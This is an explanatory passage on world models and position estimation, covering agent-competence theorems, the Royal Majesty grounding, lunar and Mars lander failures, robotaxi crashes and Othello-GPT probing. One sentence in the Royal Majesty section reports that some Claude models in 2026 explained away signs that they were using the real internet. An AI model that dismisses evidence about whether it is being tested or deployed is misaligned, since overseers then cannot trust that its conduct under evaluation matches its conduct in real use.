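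Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the competence condition. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What the theorem leaves open

Herbert doesn't contradict the theorem, because it had one fixed task and could not accept new goals. The paper also proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. It only has to know which action is best, and we can't infer anything about the probabilities from its choices. These results are compatible with many reactive robots, but they count against Brooks's hope of reaching general intelligence without a model of the world.

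A defender of Brooks can still object to the term "world model". The theorem shows that the information is in the policy but, as the paper acknowledges, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would pass the test too. Such a table is very different from Shakey's database, but it can be wrong about the world in the same way.

The guarantee is also weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error bound is about 0.005 when n = 101 and δ = 0.1. That is five times the probability, so even a highly competent agent may treat the event as impossible. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the current state perfectly, so it does not cover errors about where things are.

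*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they cannot fully see. For random choices, the proof needs δ below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between every pair of alternatives by tossing a coin. The extension to partly observed worlds is odder, because it applies even if every state looks the same. The proof's goals have no deadline, so after its first action an agent can achieve them as well as possible by moving at random. It needs the probability only to choose that first action, and it may reach a goal without being able to tell.

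This works because the goals refer to the true states of the world. If they refer only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks alike can perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes does not settle how much could be recovered about them in less extreme cases, and notes that penalising slow agents might make the result false. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about a warehouse robot that must work out its position from partial evidence.

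Both versions also assume that the probabilities stay the same. If somebody repairs the sticky door so that it always opens, the agent's choices will still imply 7 in 10 unless it adjusts to recent experience. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can recover an agent's own model instead of the true one if the agent acts almost as well as possible according to its own model. Somebody could then compare the 7 in 10 with the repaired door, but they would have to query the agent to get the figure, because it need not be stored as a separate entry that a programmer could read and correct.

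## A ship and a lunar lander that lost their true position

A navigation computer shows its estimate of position on a screen, so people can check it far more easily than the probabilities implicit in a policy, but someone still has to do so. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground about 17 miles west of its planned track while the displays on its bridge showed it on the track. The ship's autopilot never compared its estimated position with an independent measurement. In April 2023 the lunar lander Hakuto-R calculated that it had reached the surface while it was still about 5 km up. Its software had rejected a correct measurement.

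### Thirty-three hours of dead reckoning

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The route crossed more than 500 nautical miles of open ocean and then turned north through marked traffic lanes, which keep large ships clear of the shoals around Nantucket Island. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage from instrument records and the officers' testimony.

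The ship took its position from a GPS receiver. The cable to the antenna lay loose across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and somebody had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable began to separate from the antenna and the signal cut out. It returned briefly, then disappeared for good at 13:12. The NTSB could not determine what had pulled the cable loose.

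The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had set it up to do. It started from the last satellite position and added the ship's motion, calculated from the gyrocompass heading and the speed log's reading. This calculation leaves out anything that pushes a ship sideways. The wind was blowing from the east-northeast at about 16 knots. The NTSB estimates that such a wind could produce a current of 0.32 knots, or about 8 miles a day. The wind also pushed directly on the ship's tall sides.

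Royal Majesty grounded at 22:25 on 10 June, 10 miles east of Nantucket. The NTSB writes that the position error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, but its timeline gives about 33. The error had reached 17 miles by then, an average of roughly half a mile an hour. According to its speed record, the ship had covered about 600 miles in that time, so the error was just under 3 per cent of the distance. That is not much worse than the error of the uncalibrated robots that Borenstein and colleagues drove around a square.

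### Why the displays agreed

To detect bad position data, the autopilot estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and compared it with the receiver's position. If the two were more than 200 metres apart, a loud alarm sounded. Otherwise the autopilot accepted the receiver's position, corrected the ship's course and started its next calculation from that position.

This is a sound test as long as the receiver has satellites, because wind and current affect the satellite position and not the dead reckoning. Once the cable had come loose, both devices were doing the same sum with the same compass and speed log:

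receiver's position = starting position + logged motion

autopilot's position = starting position + logged motion

true position = starting position + logged motion + drift

The residual therefore stayed close to zero no matter how far the ship drifted. The robot that counted the turns of its own wheels had the same problem, but on the ship two separate devices appeared to confirm each other.

The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on a screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. It also closed a switch that could have sounded an external alarm, but the installers had not connected one. It marked the position data it sent as invalid, but the autopilot did not read that mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that any device using the data would check it. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected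 a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. The messages still carried the code "GP", which to the autopilot's designers meant a position from satellites, even though the position no longer came from them.

From 13:12, an automatic recorder at the back of the bridge logged a constant speed of 12.7 knots and a course that jumped between 197° and 0°, while the ship was steering about 336°. Nobody on the bridge acted on the record, but it later helped investigators find the time of the failure.

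The officers had seen the GPS signal become erratic before, for a few minutes at a time. The map on the radar screen would jump about, which usually set off the loud alarm, and they had come to rely on that alarm to tell them when the GPS was wrong. On this voyage the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent. The three officers who took turns on watch knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but they apparently copied the coordinates from the screen hour after hour without taking in the letters beside them.

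### What Loran and the buoys could have told the crew

Loran-C, a system that finds position from radio stations on land, apparently worked throughout. When the master had it checked after the grounding, it showed the ship's true position. The autopilot could take its position from GPS or Loran but could not compare the two. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour using coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart matched the screen and provided no independent check.

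The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the Loran position about a mile southeast of the GPS position. With the error growing by half a mile an hour, the ship should by then have been about 14 miles west of the GPS position. His testimony is hard to reconcile with a working Loran set, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The second officer, who had the next watch, said he regarded Loran as a backup for when GPS failed, but he could not know that GPS had failed without checking another source.

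The master made his own check by asking whether his officers had seen the buoys. The first, called BA, marked the entrance to the traffic lanes. At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo about where and when he expected that buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, but he thought the GPS made a visual sighting unnecessary. The echo probably came from a different buoy, AR, which marked a wreck 15 miles from BA. Radar was an independent sensor, but it couldn't show which buoy had produced the echo. The officer identified the buoy from the ship's supposed position, then took the echo as confirmation of that position.

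More evidence arrived during the second officer's watch.

| Time | Evidence | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 20:30 | A lookout reports a yellow light to port, and soon afterwards both lookouts report high red lights. | The second officer acknowledges the reports and does nothing. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, normally out of sight from the lanes. |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radios a cruise ship and gives its position. | Nobody on the ship acts on it. The NTSB thought this reasonable, because the call conveyed no urgency. |
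| By 21:45 | The next buoy, BB, has not appeared. | The second officer tells the master that he has seen it. |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead. | The second officer acknowledges the report, and the ship sails through it. |

The second officer later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. The missing buoy was a residual, but he attributed it to the radar and kept his belief about the position, much as some Claude models in 2026 explained away signs that they were using the real internet. The master had tried to check only one thing, and the second officer's false report left him with a false belief about it.

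Two instrument settings made the error harder to notice. The second officer had reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. The depth alarm was normally set to sound with less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the normal setting, it might have sounded 40 minutes before the grounding.

At about 22:20 the ship swerved. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at the 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The ship ran aground before the helmsman could turn it. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB blamed the officers' reliance on automation, their training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's inaction. The design deserves a large share of the blame, because the crew had learned to trust an alarm that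 could not respond to this failure.

### How a Kalman filter decides what to accept

Navigation software often has to choose between an estimate and a reading that contradicts it, as the second officer did. Many systems use a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It is a state estimator like the four-square robot's, but for quantities that vary continuously, such as altitude. It keeps a best estimate and a variance instead of a probability for every possible altitude. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the error.

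The following example uses invented numbers and is not code from ispace, the Japanese company that built Hakuto-R. ispace has not said whether its lander used this kind of filter. Suppose a lander measures its height above the ground once a second.

1. The filter predicts the next altitude from the last estimate and the rate of descent. The prediction is 8,000 m with a standard deviation of 30 m, so its variance is 30² = 900.
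2. The altimeter reads 8,060 m. The residual is 8,060 − 8,000 = 60 m.
3. The filter works out how large a residual to expect. The altimeter's own errors have a standard deviation of 40 m, a variance of 1,600. Adding the two variances gives 2,500, so the residual should have a standard deviation of 50 m.
4. A gate rejects any reading whose residual is more than three standard deviations, here 150 m. This reading passes.
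5. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction, called the gain, is the prediction's share of the total variance: 900 / 2,500 = 0.36. The new estimate is 8,000 + 0.36 × 60 = 8,021.6 m, and its variance falls to 0.64 × 900 = 576.

Before the next reading, the filter adds 324 to the variance because the lander's motion over the next second is uncertain. That brings the variance back to 900, so the gate stays at 150 m.

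The gate keeps the filter from using grossly wrong readings. If a glitch made the altimeter read zero at 8,000 m, a filter without a gate would lower its estimate by 0.36 × 8,000 = 2,880 m. If the filter's assumptions are right and its errors follow a bell curve, the gate will reject only about one good reading in 370.

Now suppose the lander crosses the rim of a crater and the ground drops by 3,000 m. The filter predicts an altitude of 8,000 m, but the altimeter correctly reads 11,000 m. The residual of 3,000 m is 60 standard deviations, so the gate rejects the reading. The filter keeps its prediction and continues by dead reckoning. It rejects the next reading too, because that one is also about 3,000 m higher than predicted.

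The filter becomes less certain with each rejection, so the gate slowly widens. But each second adds only 324 to the variance, so the gate would take 3,079 seconds, or about 51 minutes, to reach the 3,000 m needed to let the correct readings in. In less than seven minutes, a lander descending at 20 metres a second would calculate that it had reached the ground.

The mistake is the 30 m uncertainty, which is reasonable over a plain but far too small at a crater rim. If the designers had set the filter's uncertainty about ground height near the rim to 1,500 m, the gate would have been about 4,500 m wide and the gain 0.999. The same altimeter reading would then have passed and moved the estimate to 10,998 m.

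A very large residual means that the sensor or the model is wrong, but its size does not show which. Later readings can help, because a broken altimeter may stick at one value or jump about, while a working one over a crater floor will show a height that falls in step with the descent. A designer could make the filter restart from the rejected readings once, say, ten in a row are consistent with one another and with the known speed. This would correct the error in the example within ten seconds, but the filter would also accept a faulty altimeter that always read 3,000 m too high.

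### Hakuto-R at the crater rim

Hakuto-R began its descent from about 100 km on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, and was due to land an hour later. ispace (2023) found from the flight data that the measured altitude rose sharply as the lander passed over a crater rim, a cliff about 3 km high. The measurement differed from the lander's own estimate by more than the software allowed, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and blocked its readings from then on. Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129* that the laser range finder was correctly reporting the depth of the Atlas crater, where the lander was supposed to touch down.

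The rest of the descent went almost exactly to plan, except that the lander was 5 km too high. When its estimated altitude was zero, it was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre a second. It kept sinking slowly until its fuel ran out and then, ispace believes, fell to the surface. The company does not explain why the error was about 5 km when the cliff was 3 km high. Dead reckoning may account for some of the difference, since an altitude estimate drifts without readings to correct it.

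At the rim, the software compared the reading with its estimate and registered the mismatch. The divergence became silent only when the software stopped using the sensor. The missing touchdown was another clue, because a craft at zero altitude and still moving down should have touched something. Shakey's pushing routine used a missing touch to detect that a box was not where the model placed it. ispace describes no comparable use of the missing touchdown, and even with such a check, the lander may not have had enough fuel left by then to land from 5 km.

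According to ispace, the filter was a precaution against hardware faults. The company traced the failure partly to changing the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021. It had run many simulations of the landing, but they did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. Smith described the same limitation after the moonrise alarm, that a simulator cannot test for conditions its designers left out.

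### Schiaparelli below the ground

The European Space Agency (ESA) had lost a Mars lander, Schiaparelli, in October 2016 after nearly the opposite error. The lander's software accepted readings from a good sensor but combined them with a wrong estimate of which way up the craft was.

When the parachute opened, the craft swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor set a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the craft was turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, puts the resulting error in the estimated orientation at about 165 degrees. The software therefore estimated that the lander was nearly upside down, although it was soon hanging steadily under its parachute.

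The radar then measured the distance to the ground along the craft's axis. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt:

altitude = distance × cos(tilt)

For a craft hanging straight down, the cosine is 1, so a radar distance of 4,000 m means an altitude of 4,000 m. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, which turns the same 4,000 m into an altitude of about −3,900 m. (The 4,000 m is an example, not a figure from the flight.)

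The software checked the radar against the rotation and acceleration measurements, and the check failed for more than five seconds. It then used the radar anyway, because the designers had correctly reasoned that landing without it was impossible. The radar's readings were also correct, but the software had no step for checking its orientation estimate and no rule for treating an altitude below ground as an error.

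The software released the parachute because its altitude estimate was below the limit for doing so. It then fired the thrusters, but turned them off after three seconds because the craft's estimated energy, which depended on altitude, was far below the threshold for landing. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), the thrusters should have fired for 30 seconds, and the computer went on to activate systems meant for use on the ground. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 km and hit Mars at about 540 km/h.

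Tolker-Nielsen also reports that the parachute simulations left out the sideways movements that occur as the parachute inflates, and that the test bench could not feed realistic motion into the rotation sensor. The computer's check detected a contradiction, but the engineers had decided in advance how the computer would respond, using a model in which that contradiction did not arise.

### Errors that no residual can show

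Hakuto-R's and Schiaparelli's errors both produced large residuals, but Royal Majesty's alarm could not have produced one, even with a perfect filter and a well-chosen gate. Engineers call the relevant property observability. A quantity is observable if someone who knows how the system behaves can work out its value from the readings over time. If two different values would always give the same readings, no calculation on those readings can tell them apart, and an error in that quantity never shows up in a residual.

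The ship's case has two unknowns: p, its distance west of the planned track in miles, and c, its westward drift in miles an hour, treated as constant for simplicity. After one hour, the ship is p + c miles west of the track. Whether anyone can find p and c depends on what they measure.

| Measurement | Reading now | Reading an hour later | What the two readings determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading and forward speed | does not depend on p or c | does not depend on p or c | neither |
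| Sideways drift | c | c | the drift, but not the position |
| Loran position | p | p + c | both |

If Loran put the ship 7 miles west of its track and an hour later 7.5 miles west, the navigator would know both the position and the half-mile drift. A drift meter alone would measure the half mile but could not reveal an error in the starting position. In the usual mathematical test, each reading becomes a row of numbers showing how much it depends on the starting error p and the hourly drift c. Loran gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), two independent rows, which are enough to solve for both unknowns. The drift meter gives (0, 1) twice, so the second row adds nothing. Designers can apply the test before building anything, because it depends only on what the instruments measure, not on their actual readings.

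Observability also depends on the readings a program uses, rather than on those that exist. Anyone who looked at the Loran set could observe the ship's position, but the alarm did not use the Loran readings. If nothing else on board Hakuto-R measured height, its software made the altitude unobservable when it blocked the range finder.

Even an error that can't be observed can be anticipated, however. A filter that allows for an unknown drift of about half a mile an hour will show that its position could be off by half a mile after one hour and 16 miles after 33. Shakey's programs similarly let the estimated error grow until the robot took a picture of a landmark. A crew can't locate the ship from such an estimate, but they can use it to decide when to look outside. Royal Majesty's main console showed dead-reckoned positions exactly as it had shown satellite positions.

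### Adding an independent sensor

The NTSB recommended that integrated bridge systems take positions from several independent receivers, compare them, and sound an alarm that continues until someone turns it off. It also wanted manufacturers to analyze how each part could fail and how the rest of the system would respond, as the aviation industry did. Such an analysis would probably have revealed that the receiver's dead reckoning kept the autopilot's alarm from sounding. STN Atlas later took steps to keep receivers capable of dead reckoning out of its systems.

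Off Bermuda, the officers expected the GPS and Loran positions to agree only to within about a mile, so an alarm comparing them would have needed a wide threshold there. An alarm set at 1.5 miles would have sounded after about three hours of drift, 30 hours before the grounding. Near the American coast, where the two positions normally agreed to within 500 metres, the threshold could have been much tighter.

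The sensors need to fail for different reasons. A second receiver on the same antenna cable would have lost its signal at the same moment, and a second rotation sensor of the same type on Schiaparelli would have reached its limit during the same swing. If two independent sensors disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. A third sensor can resolve this if it agrees with one of them, although every extra instrument adds weight, cost and false alarms.

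ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed in June 2025 for want of altitude readings. After the first crash, the company had undertaken to improve the software and simulate a wider range of landings. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports the company's view that its software fixes had worked. This time the fault was in the laser range finder. Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports that it provided no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile up, too late to slow down. According to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, contact ended 193 metres above the surface with the lander moving at 42 metres a second, less than five seconds from impact at that speed.

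A better gate could not have helped Resilience, because for most of the descent there was no valid reading to accept. ispace (2025) ruled out a wrongly mounted sensor and concluded that the range finder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. The company planned to reconsider its choice of landing sensors for its next two missions and test them more thoroughly, at an extra cost of up to 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million).

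## Self-driving cars that misread a pedestrian

A self-driving car has to track everything near it that moves (perception) and estimate what each thing will do next (prediction). In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg almost six seconds before hitting and killing her, but did not predict that she would cross its path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi (a driverless taxi) hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Neither crash resulted from a broken sensor.

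A mistake in perception is an error about the present state, such as taking a person for a vehicle. A mistake in prediction is usually an error in the car's model of how that state changes. A car may also lack everyday knowledge, such as that people cross roads where they aren't supposed to.

### Nine labels in under six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with cameras, radars and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined the sensors' readings and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's records to reconstruct how these labels led to the crash.

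The label largely determined the prediction. The software generally expected a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It expected pedestrians to cross only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still work out from a pedestrian's movement that she was crossing, provided that it kept labelling her as a pedestrian. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

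velocity = (latest position − earlier position) / time between them

predicted position = latest position + velocity × time ahead

If a pedestrian crosses a road at 5 feet a second, software can use two positions recorded a second apart to predict that she will be 20 feet further across in four seconds, perhaps in front of the car. It can't calculate her velocity from a single position. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label, so each change left it with only one position.

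Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the road at about 10 p.m. The car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none that crosses the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the left lane and stationary |
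| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same label long enough to have some history, but its prediction was still wrong because it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer to the right of what it took to be a stationary object. Herzberg was walking to the right, so 0.3 seconds later the car could no longer pass her on that side.

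The readings contradicted these predictions. An object that Uber's software had predicted would stay still was several feet further across the road a second later. The software accepted the new readings but could not detect this difference, or residual, because it had deleted the object's earlier positions. Hakuto-R's software had instead kept its estimate and rejected its sensor readings. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

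The system was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's staff knew to expect them. The company trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Beside the crash site, the median had brick paving that looked like a path, and signs telling pedestrians not to cross there. A person who saw both would probably guess that some people crossed there anyway.

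### A second without braking

When the software finally placed Herzberg in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another route, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

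Once that second had passed, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It was too late to prevent the collision, so the software sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The limits on braking mattered at least as much as the delay. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. Police found that the car could brake hard enough on that road to stop from 43 mph in about 68 feet, not counting the time the brakes take to engage. Uber's limits allowed less braking force and required the force to build up gradually. Under those limits, the car would probably have hit her at more than 30 mph even if it had started braking at once.

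Volvo's emergency braking could have provided a second check, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

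The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the automated system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors.

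The operator did fail at her job, but Uber had made it harder. It had dropped the second operator from its cars a few months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings of operators at work. People are bad at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, and the NTSB cites its investigation of the Royal Majesty as part of the evidence. Uber's design relied on the operator to notice what the software had missed, but didn't alert her when the software needed help.

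Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers knew which crash they had to prevent when they made these changes, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

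### A side impact in San Francisco

A car can also label an object correctly and still mispredict its movement. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Recalls* describes a robotaxi that ran into the back of a bus at about 10 mph. The software had recognised the bus as articulated, with a joint in the middle, and predicted that the rear would follow the front. When the bus pulled out, the front section disappeared from view. According to The Robot Report, the car kept responding to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear, and braked too late.

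Cruise's more serious crash happened on 2 October 2023. The engineering firm Exponent analysed it in a report that Cruise (2024) filed, partly redacted, with California regulators. A woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal and paused in the lane next to the robotaxi's, where a human-driven Nissan hit her. The Nissan carried her forward and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

The robotaxi's software had predicted where the Nissan and the woman were each heading, but not that they might collide. When the Nissan hit her, she landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The robotaxi started to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

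The software then had to determine what had happened. The Autopian quotes Exponent's finding that just before the impact the lidar could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly recorded her as beside the car instead of in front of it. Each of the car's later actions resulted from this error or another one.

| What the software had recorded | What was true | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
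| Something had hit its side. | Its front had hit a woman, who was now underneath. | It chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. |
| It had not reached an acceptable place to stop, because its map mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. | It was already in the outermost lane. | It drove forward with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. |
| One wheel's rotation no longer matched the others'. | Her body was resisting the car's movement. | It stopped immediately, after about 20 feet. |

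Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the road. The car would have stayed where it was if its stored map had been correct, even though it had recorded the wrong type of impact. The dragging therefore required both the perception error and the map error.

The software's critical error was misjudging where the pedestrian was. Unlike in Tempe, the changing labels did not matter. Exponent found that the software responded to a collision with a pedestrian the same way as to a collision with anything else that was not a vehicle.

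The car had other evidence that something was wrong. Its left front wheel ran over the pedestrian 0.23 seconds after contact, which set off the anti-lock brakes, according to Exponent's analysis as reported by The Autopian. Her lower legs stayed in view of a side camera, and the software detected them briefly without labelling or tracking them. The mismatch between the wheels was a large residual, but the software treated it as a fault in the car, which happened to be enough to make the car stop. Exponent points out that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

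Exponent's report came with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, so the claim that a human driver would also have hit the pedestrian calls for some caution. The account of the dragging is harder to dismiss as favouring the firm's clients.

Cruise's staff also misunderstood the crash at first. Shortly after midnight, its press team drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. An engineer told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and by morning more than 100 employees knew. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended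 the company's permit for driverless cars three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled its software because, according to the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should stay still.

### Floods, closed roads and hand signals

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has since become the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. Its recalls are usually software updates. Because its cars share the same software, an error found in one may be present in thousands, but the company can also correct them all at once. In 2025 it recalled more than 1,200 cars after minor crashes into obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

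The clearest case of missing knowledge came on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. The company recalled 3,791 cars. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that on faster roads the cars could detect standing water and slow down without stopping. Perception therefore worked at least in part, but the software lacked a sound way to decide when water makes a road impassable. It may also have been unable to measure the depth, since a flat surface hides the road below. While working on a permanent fix, Waymo restricted where its cars could go in bad weather and updated their maps. These measures keep the cars away from floods but don't improve their judgement of water.

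The next recall came after Waymo's cars had driven into closed construction zones on freeways at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software may have failed to recognise the zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. If the fault was only in its priorities, the car could have had the right information about the closure and still driven in. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a solution.

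In November 2026, Waymo issued another recall, this one over closed freeway lanes and covering all 4,488 of its cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the second recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The words "stay stopped" suggest that the cars did stop at first. If so, the more likely fault is that the software doesn't account for how long an officer's instruction lasts, since a driver is supposed to wait even after the officer's hand drops or a gap opens in the traffic. A failure to keep detecting the gesture could have the same result.

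Other incidents are harder to classify. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* mentions complaints that the cars failed to yield to school buses in Austin, and robotaxis that halted in San Francisco traffic during power cuts in December 2025, but gives no cause for either. A car that passes a stopped school bus may have missed the bus's warning signals, predicted that no child would step out, or lacked a rule to wait. The halted cars, which caused gridlock, may have lacked a rule for roads without working signals, but stopping alone does not show which part of the software failed.

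In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. If so, the car's perception worked as soon as the child was detectable. The remaining question is whether the car should have predicted that a child might be hidden from view and driven more slowly. Waymo says that its car hit the child at a much lower speed than an attentive human driver would have, but that comparison depends on how fast the human driver is assumed to have been going.

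### What a crash rate counts

Waymo, however, claims to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on more than 170 million driverless miles, according to the Los Angeles Times. If "13 times safer" means one-thirteenth as many crashes per mile, that is a reduction of about 92 per cent.

Waymo collected the data behind this figure and has an interest in the result. The comparison also depends on where the human drivers drive, because city streets have more pedestrians per mile than freeways. Choosing human drivers on more dangerous roads would make the robotaxis look better. It also matters whether the data count minor crashes the same way for both groups. A company has to report collisions that a private driver might never mention, which would make the robotaxis look worse.

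Even a fair crash rate would leave out most of the errors behind the 2026 recalls. The empty car in the Texas flood hit nobody, and a car that enters a closed freeway may leave it undamaged. The rate measures how often errors lead to crashes, which matters most to pedestrians, but a world model can be wrong many times before anyone is in the way. By Cruise's count, the San Francisco crash was the first time in more than five million miles that one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. Those miles had given the company almost no evidence about how its software would respond to a person under the car.

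## Transformers trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits

Researchers can't measure how accurately a robotaxi's software represents a city, because nobody can list everything it should represent. They can measure this for small artificial worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. They train a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, to predict the next item in sequences from such a world, then test whether it has learned how that world works or only which items tend to follow which. The results are mixed, partly because the tests measure different things.

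### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, each written as the name of a square, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent. Memorisation does not explain the first version's low error rate, which rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every game with a particular opening from the training data.

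Researchers tested whether the model kept track of the board by training a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is on each square from the model's activations. The probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when it used activations from an untrained model.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the model continue. Its predicted moves closely matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, which is strong evidence that the model was using its record of the board.

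That first probe needed a hidden layer because a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong. But the linear probe's accuracy depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed them from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty", as seen by the player about to move, and the linear probe then classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. The researchers could also flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer.

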